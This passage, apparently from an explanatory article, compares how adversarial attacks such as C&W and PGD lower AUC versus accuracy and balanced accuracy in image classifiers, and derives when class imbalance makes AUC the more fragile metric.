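| 20 | 0.252 | 0.402 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.377 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.377 |

When AUC is 0, at least one class must be entirely misclassified, so accuracy can be at most 0.5 if the classes are of equal size. In another test, where the attacker also altered the network's internal values, AUC was 0, meaning the ranking was completely reversed, but accuracy was close to 0.5, about what random guessing would give.

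In *AdAUC*, attacks designed to cause wrong labels also greatly lowered AUC. One of them, C&W, tries to make a wrong class's output exceed the right one's. AUC was lower under C&W than under 20-step PGD for 16 of the 18 networks tested. For the CIFAR-100-LT network trained with the AUC loss but without adversarial training, AUC fell to 0.0035 under C&W, compared with 0.1214 under PGD. When an attacker can alter every image, it may matter little whether the attack targets accuracy or AUC, because both kinds of attack push most scores in the same direction.

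Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, report similar trends in AUC and balanced accuracy across five medical image sets, using clean images and images with blur, noise and other corruptions. For attacked images, they give only balanced accuracy, which fell from 76.1% to 57.5% on one set of tissue images even after adversarial training. The similar trends are therefore evidence about accidental corruption, not deliberate attacks. They also involve balanced accuracy, the metric that Cortes and Mohri's result links most closely to AUC.

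On unattacked data, Zhou and Skiena also found that AUC, balanced accuracy and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) broadly agreed. For two versions of logistic regression, however, balanced accuracy and F1 varied more than AUC across 50 data sets. They suggest the decision functions may have needed calibration, which would affect balanced accuracy and F1 because both depend on a threshold, but not the ranking that AUC measures.

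AUC and accuracy agree on average but can differ widely for individual models. Cortes and Mohri prove that the average AUC over all classifications with a given number of errors rises with accuracy, and equals it when the classes are the same size. But the spread around that average grows with the number of errors and is widest when the classes are uneven. On one set of 194 breast cancer records, a method designed to improve AUC locally had an accuracy of 69.5% and an AUC of 59.3%. RankBoost, which optimises the whole ranking, had a lower accuracy, 65.5%, but an AUC of 80.4%.

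### Conditions that make AUC the more fragile metric

Whether AUC falls further than accuracy depends on how many members of the other class an altered example can overtake. Suppose a positive can drop below a share q of the negatives that it currently outranks. AUC then falls by q/n. If the positive can also cross the threshold, accuracy falls by 1/(n + m) and balanced accuracy by 1/(2n). AUC therefore falls further than accuracy when

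q > n/(n + m),

and further than balanced accuracy when q > 1/2.

If 1% of the examples are positive, an altered positive has to pass just over 1% of the negatives for AUC to fall further than accuracy. In the ten-score data, 40% of the examples are positive, so it would have to pass more than 40% of the negatives. With a reach of 0.14, the best target is the positive at 0.40, which can pass only a third of them, so one alteration can lower accuracy more than AUC.

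AUC can fall further than accuracy much more easily than it can fall further than balanced accuracy. In an example with 50 positives and 950 negatives, the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is 0.95 and the attacker's reach is 0.5. The best target for lowering AUC is a positive in the middle of the negatives. The attacker can push it below about a fifth of them, which lowers AUC by about 0.004. Pushing one positive across the threshold lowers accuracy by 0.001 and balanced accuracy by 0.010. With this reach, AUC falls about four times as far as accuracy but less than half as far as balanced accuracy.

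The attacker also needs access to the rare class, because altering one of the 950 negatives can lower AUC by at most 1/950, almost the same as the 1/1,000 limit for accuracy. Rare examples may also be easier to attack. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), logistic regression classified fewer of the rare class correctly as the imbalance grew, both with and without an attack. Adversarial training increased the rare class's errors under attack. Such errors can lower balanced accuracy as much as AUC. A positive that already ranks below many negatives also has fewer correctly ordered pairs to lose.

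Imbalance helps an attacker much more than ordinary sampling error suggests. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) bounds the error in estimating the best achievable error rate and AUC from a sample. As the share of positives falls from 50% to 1%, the bound for AUC becomes about five times as wide, while the bound for the error rate does not change. Over the same range, the largest drop in AUC that one altered example can cause becomes 50 times as large.

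With a small budget, the drop in AUC also depends on whether the attacker is trying to change the order of the scores. An attacker who only wants to change predicted labels will choose examples near the threshold and has no reason to move them further once they cross it. If few examples of the other class score close to the threshold, this attack may barely change AUC, even when altering the same number of other examples would lower it substantially.
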